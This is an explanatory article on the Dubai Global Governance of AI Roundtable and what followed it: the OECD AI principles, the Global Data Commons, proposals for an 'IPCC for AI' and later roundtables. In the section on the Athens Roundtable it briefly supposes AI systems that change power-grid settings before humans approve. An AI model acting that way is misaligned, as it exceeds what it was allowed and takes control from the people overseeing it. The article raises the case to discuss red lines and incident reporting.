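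Havrda also argued that governments might have to force change in education because school systems are so hard to reform. He gave the example of seat belts, which became normal after the law required them. The comparison is not very close, because a seat-belt law requires one simple action that police can check, while his account contains no specific requirement for schools.

### Medium-term risks and AGI

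Havrda's first general takeaway was that people had neglected the medium term. He believed that experts understood immediate risks, such as those to privacy and cybersecurity, relatively well, and existential risks too. That was generous about existential risks, since the Future of Humanity Institute had described the governance of advanced AI as neglected only a year earlier. But he was right that, because laws take longer to write than AI takes to change, governments should picture its effects a few years ahead, find the moments when a decision could still alter them, and prepare rules for those moments. Early rules rest on forecasts, so a government that acts too soon may regulate a problem that never arrives. If it waits for evidence, companies and users may already depend on the technology.

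For AGI itself, Havrda wanted a much more collaborative effort, such as a "CERN for AI", modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund together. Countries would pool money, computers and leading researchers in one secure project, with incentives for private AGI efforts to join. This could reduce the pressure to cut corners in a race. However, governments and companies expect far more commercial and military advantage from AGI than from particle physics. Those in the lead would have the least reason to join, and any of them could keep a second project at home. Havrda's demand for the "highest security possible" would also make the laboratory unlike CERN, which shares its science openly.

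He also wanted agreements on distributing the benefits of AGI, perhaps through a separate body representing governments, the public, NGOs and businesses. Developers might, for instance, promise to pay part of any very large profits into a fund that the body would distribute. Parties may find it easier to accept fair terms early, when they do not yet know who will succeed. But the promise would be hard to enforce, because whoever built AGI first might become rich and powerful enough to ignore it.

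Havrda did not say which group these two ideas came from, but it may have been the one on governing AGI. Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, chaired the session that Faggella attended. Faggella told the group about his firm's survey of AI researchers on what successful governance would require. He wrote in Emerj that Mallah "did a good job thinking through possibilities", but did not list them.

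AGI had a more definite place than in 2018, when the organisers left sentient machines out of their main points, but it was only one of 14 topics. The groups on future technology and on safe and secure AI could also have discussed long-term safety, although the organisers paired safe and secure AI with cybersecurity, which suggests more immediate problems. Participants could choose only one topic per cluster, so anyone who chose AGI could not join the groups on developing countries, the courts or smart governance. If the 250 participants had divided evenly among those four topics, about 60 would have chosen AGI.

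Juárez Mojica's account does not mention AGI. Faggella thought AGI was "not the primary focus" in AI policy generally but was "on the map", and that policy experts were beginning to consider that it could happen. Some guests had a strong interest in AGI, including Jaan Tallinn, who had also come in 2018, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber.

The balance was understandable, since regulators already had to deal with cameras, drones and biased software. But Havrda's argument about slow laws applies even more strongly to AGI, because the institutions he wanted would take years to negotiate. In an hour, participants could suggest a joint laboratory, but not work out who would pay for it, who would control it or why the leading companies would join.

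### No final report

The organisers do not seem to have published a final report on the second meeting, and the background papers do not seem to be public. The minister's best-known remarks from that week predate the roundtable. On 9 February, after a session on data sharing, Al Olama told Emirates 24/7 that participants were "united in their view" of AI's potential for development and had found a common policy issue in the handling of data. The summit held a closed ministerial meeting on AI on the morning after the roundtable, where the organisers could have presented the results. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether they did, or which of the proposals from the tables had wider support.

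## Ties to the OECD and other bodies, and events after 2019

GGAR left no final report in 2019. The OECD's expert group on AI, known as AIGO, held its last meeting on 8 and 9 February in the Dubai hotel that also housed the roundtable, and approved a text that led to the OECD AI Principles. GGAR met the next day, so the principles probably did not come from it, although the two events shared a host, a venue and some guests.

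### AIGO and the OECD principles

The OECD had worked on AI policy since 2016. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form an expert group (AIGO) on principles for AI, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). More than 50 people joined, from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. They met in Paris in September and November 2018 and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2019. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, already mentioned the plan for a formal recommendation in 2019 in its notice about the September meeting, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. AIGO therefore had its mandate, its goal and most of its text before its members travelled to Dubai.

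Juárez Mojica, who represented Mexico in the group, reported that members reviewed the text and its structure thoroughly in Dubai and broadly approved it. He also helped lead a subgroup that had to define AI. The subgroup wanted a definition that was technically sound, clear to non-specialists and flexible enough to accommodate new technology. It presented its proposal at the same meeting, with explanatory diagrams.

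The definition in the OECD's 2019 text probably comes from that proposal. It covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence their surroundings. Software that predicts whether a defendant will offend again fits easily, but a chatbot that writes an essay fits less well, because an essay is not a prediction, recommendation or decision. In November 2023, after four and a half years, the OECD added "content" to the list of outputs and dropped the requirement that people define the objectives.

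After the Dubai meeting, the Committee on Digital Economy Policy turned AIGO's paper into a draft recommendation and consulted other parts of the OECD. World Privacy Forum's *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (2019) records that the committee approved the final draft in Paris on 15 March. Ministers adopted the recommendation on 22 May. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the adopters as the OECD's 36 members at the time and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The UAE, which had hosted the experts' last meeting, was not among them. In June, the G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's, extending the reach of the OECD principles to countries outside the organisation, such as China.

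The recommendation is soft law. Its five principles for everyone involved with AI cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. Another five points, for governments, cover research, data and infrastructure, regulation, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. The Summary Report by GGAR's organisers on the 2018 meeting had made several similar points.

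| GGAR Summary Report, 2018 | OECD Recommendation, 2019 |
|---|---|
| A level of human agency is essential | Safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination" |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Controlled environments for testing AI systems |
| Data exchanges | Data trusts and similar ways to share data safely and legally |
| Measures of impact that include well-being | Well-being as part of the first principle |
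| New skills for citizens | Training throughout people's working lives |

These ideas were common in 2018. Financial regulators were already using sandboxes, for example. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that AIGO took anything from GGAR. The 2019 roundtable cannot have influenced AIGO's text, because the experts had finished it the day before. Someone could have raised a point from the roundtable with the committee in March, but there is no record of this.

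The 2018 roundtable could have had some influence through people who belonged to both groups. The OECD lists Cyrus Hodes as AIGO's member for the UAE and Nicolas Miailhe as an invited expert from the AI Initiative. Both had helped organise GGAR and would have known its results, but they were two of more than 50 members, and neither led a subgroup. The OECD thanked the UAE's AI ministry for hosting a meeting, just as it thanked MIT, but did not mention GGAR.

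### The Global Data Commons

The Global Data Commons is a better case for influence. It was a plan to pool data so that researchers, governments and companies could train AI on public problems. Its task force met on the evening of 8 February, after AIGO's first day, according to the World Governments Summit's *Global Data Commons International Task Force Roundtable* (2019). The next day, Emirates 24/7 (2019) described the session as part of the Global AI Governance Forum and wrote that the UAE had "led the development" of the platform.

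The idea predated the meeting. *Data Commons Version 1.0* (Goldstein, Gasser and Budish, 2018) set out a framework for shared data, drawn from discussions at that year's ITU AI for Good summit. At the same summit, a group called AI Commons proposed a platform to connect people who had problems to solve with people who could build AI, and ITU slides show a data commons as one of its parts. The Future Society's Civic Debate had produced a similar proposal for a global data exchange. At the Dubai meeting, supporters of these ideas began to organise a joint project.

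The summit said more than 40 institutions had sent position papers, while Emirates 24/7 reported about 35 papers. Some institutions may have written papers jointly, or the task force may not have discussed every paper. The papers described three kinds of obstacle: access to good data, technical problems, and laws and regulations. Participants thought access was the largest. Companies and public bodies collect vast amounts of data but keep them in separate, mostly incompatible systems. For instance, two hospitals may both have thousands of chest scans but label the same disease differently, so a developer cannot train one system on both sets without relabelling them. Participants also wanted international support to help developing countries process data and build their own AI.

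A year later, Mila Romanoff of UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's data innovation programme, described the project's progress in *Opportunities of Data Sharing and the Global Data Access Framework (Data Commons)* (2020). Romanoff named The Future Society, UN Global Pulse, AI Commons and the consulting firm McKinsey's Noble Intelligence programme as its leaders. The UAE government was not among them, so Emirates 24/7 seems to have used "led" to mean that the UAE hosted the first workshop.

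That workshop produced a preliminary three-year plan and an approach based on specific uses of data. At a second workshop in Geneva, participants sketched the technology and discussed why companies would share data and what the law would allow. At a third in New York, around the time of the UN General Assembly, they agreed on principles and on priorities for a first trial. By then, more than 100 institutions had taken part, and the project had been renamed the Global Data Access Framework.

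Romanoff outlined three possible trials:

- **Dubai:** combining a supermarket operator's sales records with patient data to predict where diabetes would become more common.
- **Uganda:** using data on people's movements to anticipate outbreaks of infectious disease.
- **Mexico:** using a bank's records of spending to measure how well communities recover from disasters.

The Dubai trial shows why the legal questions were hard. To find districts at risk, the supermarket could provide total sales of sugary drinks in each district, and the health authority could provide the number of new diagnoses. Analysts could compare the two without identifying any shopper or patient. But totals are a crude guide, since people also shop elsewhere and differ in age and income. A more accurate prediction might require linking each shopper's purchases to a medical file. Many people would refuse to allow this,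 and insurers might want access to the linked records.

Romanoff's slides describe the partners as "collaborating", but she marked all three plans as preliminary and illustrative, and some entries were still "tbd". The organisers still needed a business model and funding. No later record of the trials seems to be public, so the project probably stalled in or soon after 2020. AI Commons took the broader idea to the ITU. Its slides in ITU's *Roundtable on Global Initiative On AI and Data Commons* list the Dubai meeting first, followed by workshops in Montreal and Paris, and propose another round of working groups, country projects and funding.

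### An "IPCC for AI"

The UAE also wanted the roundtable to lead to a permanent body. In its national strategy, the UAE government called an intergovernmental organisation for AI "a natural evolution of the Roundtable". President Emmanuel Macron had announced in March 2018 that France wanted an "IPCC for Artificial Intelligence", and the UAE hoped to build one with France and other governments.

The comparison was to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which governments commission scientists to assess published research. The IPCC describes what is known and how certain it is, and leaves policy to others. The UAE government wanted a more ambitious body that would help governments and companies understand AI better and also lay the groundwork for regulation "in a more tangible and enforceable manner". Combining these jobs is risky, because governments have more reason to dispute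 a scientific finding if it leads directly to a rule that binds them.

France and Canada announced an International Panel on AI in December 2018, two months before GGAR's second meeting, where one topic was international cooperation under the label "IP AI". The panel became the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD hosted. In July 2024, at a summit in New Delhi, the partnership and the OECD announced that they were joining forces. None of these accounts credits GGAR or the UAE with helping to found the panel or the partnership.

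The United Nations later created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is closer to Macron's original comparison. According to the UN, its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. They released a preliminary report in New York on 1 July 2026 to give governments a common base of evidence, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Five days later, the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, for which it convened all 193 member states, according to Brookings (2026). Some participants in the 2018 roundtable had thought it too early for a single global body. The UN now has a panel to assess evidence and a forum to discuss it, but neither makes binding rules.

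The UAE supports this process. The UAE Mission to the UN (2026) said it was proud that an Emirati researcher, Tuka AlHanai, sits on the panel. Omar Al Olama, who had hosted both roundtables, spoke at the opening of the Geneva dialogue. The National (2026) reports that he called for AI to be accessible to "the many" and for an independent judiciary so that institutions like the UN could shape the technology. A judiciary would go well beyond a scientific panel and is similar to the UAE's earlier wish for something enforceable. However, the UAE's participation in a UN process in 2026 does not show that GGAR helped to start it.

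### No third roundtable

GGAR's organisers had planned to meet every year, but they do not seem to have held a third edition. Part of the reason may be that the summit itself seems to have had no regular edition in 2020 or 2021. That would explain a pause, but the summit returned in March 2022 at the site of Dubai's delayed Expo, and the organisers could have revived the roundtable then or later.

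Neither the UAE's AI ministry nor The Future Society seems to have explained why there was no third meeting. By 2020, though, there would have been less for one to do, because governments already had the OECD's principles, and France and Canada were building the panel that the UAE had hoped would grow out of GGAR.

The summit's website has an entry called *Copry Global Data Commons International Task Force Roundtable*, which is probably a copy of the 2019 entry made to test the website, with "copy" mistyped, and not evidence of a later meeting. Its speaker photographs are labelled 2022, but its description is the same as in 2019. The speakers listed are a "Minister Of Health at Urna Foundation" and a chief executive of Microsoft called Alex Mathew, though Microsoft has never had a chief executive of that name.

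### The 2024 roundtable on responsible AI

The closest thing to a successor in Dubai was a single roundtable at the 2024 summit, "Towards a Future of Responsible AI". Al Olama was again the host, and his office published a white paper on the discussion under the same title. The paper lists five people from the AI Office as its team and no outside organiser, whereas The Future Society had done much of the organising in 2018 and 2019.

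The guests were very different too. The white paper lists 33 delegates, including Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. The World Governments Summit's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI Roundtable* lists almost the same names. Officials or legislators came from eight other countries, including Egypt, Colombia, Mauritania and South Korea, so the governments present were less Western than those known to have attended in 2018. But most of the delegates worked for companies or investors. Al Olama wrote in his foreword that experts from NGOs had come, but the list names no NGO and includes nobody from the OECD, UNESCO or the IEEE. Al Olama is the only person on the list known to have attended GGAR.

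The delegates wanted a universal ethical code for AI, preferably under the United Nations, although they noted that about 160 sets of ethical guidelines already existed. They also wanted governments to rely on existing law where possible and avoid legislating for "low or non-existing risk". They mainly proposed regulating how people use AI, while leaving the underlying data and models largely alone.

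This preference came from a discussion of how language models work. Some delegates compared a model to a chess player who ranks the possible moves and picks one, except that the player has about 30 moves to choose from and the model has some 30,000 words or parts of words. A model asked why it gave an answer produces the explanation in the same way, by choosing likely words, so the explanation may not describe what led to the answer. The delegates reasoned that a law about inputs is hard to apply if nobody can trace an output back to its causes, but that a court can still forbid or restrict a harmful use.

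One delegate applied this to criminal justice and argued that people could be comfortable with machine learning in a case only if it left an audit trail. For the bail software, the trail could record the data used, the model version and the score. A defence lawyer could then check the record for mistakes, even if the software could not produce a reliable explanation of how it reached the score.

The delegates also wanted AI to be open-source "wherever and whenever possible", meaning that anyone could use and adapt it. They cited Linux, the free operating system, which runs phones, cars and much of the internet and became reliable without strict regulation. The comparison supports their view on regulating uses, since governments regulate cars and telephone networks whatever software these run on. It is less helpful on misuse, because once a developer has released a powerful model, a regulator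 can act only against the people who use it. The delegates themselves warned that "bad actors" move faster than others and care less about the law. A participant in the 2018 roundtable had raised the same objection to complete openness.

Commercial interests may have contributed to the change. Meta gave away its main models, and so did the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi laboratory whose chief executive was also a delegate. The delegates said there was "nothing to fear" from AI because it had limited ability to deal with the real world. But they also expected significant progress within five years towards systems that could reason and understand the world, so this reassurance might not hold for long. Delegates saw the UAE as an ideal convenor for global talks, according to the white paper, which was written for the UAE government.

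### The Athens Roundtable and the 2026 summit

The Future Society continued to organise international meetings elsewhere. Its Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law held its seventh edition in London on 4 December 2025, so if it has met once a year, it began in 2019, the year of the last GGAR. Its subject overlaps with GGAR's work on AI in the courts, and it has a similar format, with experts from many sectors and some closed sessions. But the Athens series has international organisations as partners. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) lists the OECD and UNESCO as partners for the London meeting, which 140 people attended.

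The London participants were much more worried about AI than the delegates in Dubai had been in 2024. They discussed international "red lines", limits that no developer or government should cross, for risks such as chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and mass manipulation. They also wanted countries to report serious AI incidents in a common format. The two proposals depend on each other. For example, a red line might forbid AI from controlling a power grid without human approval. If several grid operators report that a system has changed settings before anyone approved them, regulators learn that such systems are close to crossing the line, and may need to define "approval" more precisely. This works only if operators report honestly, which they have little reason to do if a report leads straight to a penalty.

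The London participants, unlike the UAE government in 2018, saw more value in strengthening existing forums than in relying mainly on new ones.

AI governance remained on the summit's programme in Dubai, but as part of broader discussions. On the opening day of the 2026 summit, officials, business leaders and philanthropists held a closed meeting called the "Accelerating 5X AI Transformation Dialogue". It was mostly about using AI for social benefit in areas such as learning and sustainability, but Khaleej Times' *High-level dialogue at World Government Summit* (2026) reports that participants also saw regulation and shared standards as critical. The organisers wrote in a press release carried by Zawya (2026) that the dialogue had reinforced the UAE's role as "a global convenor for AI governance".
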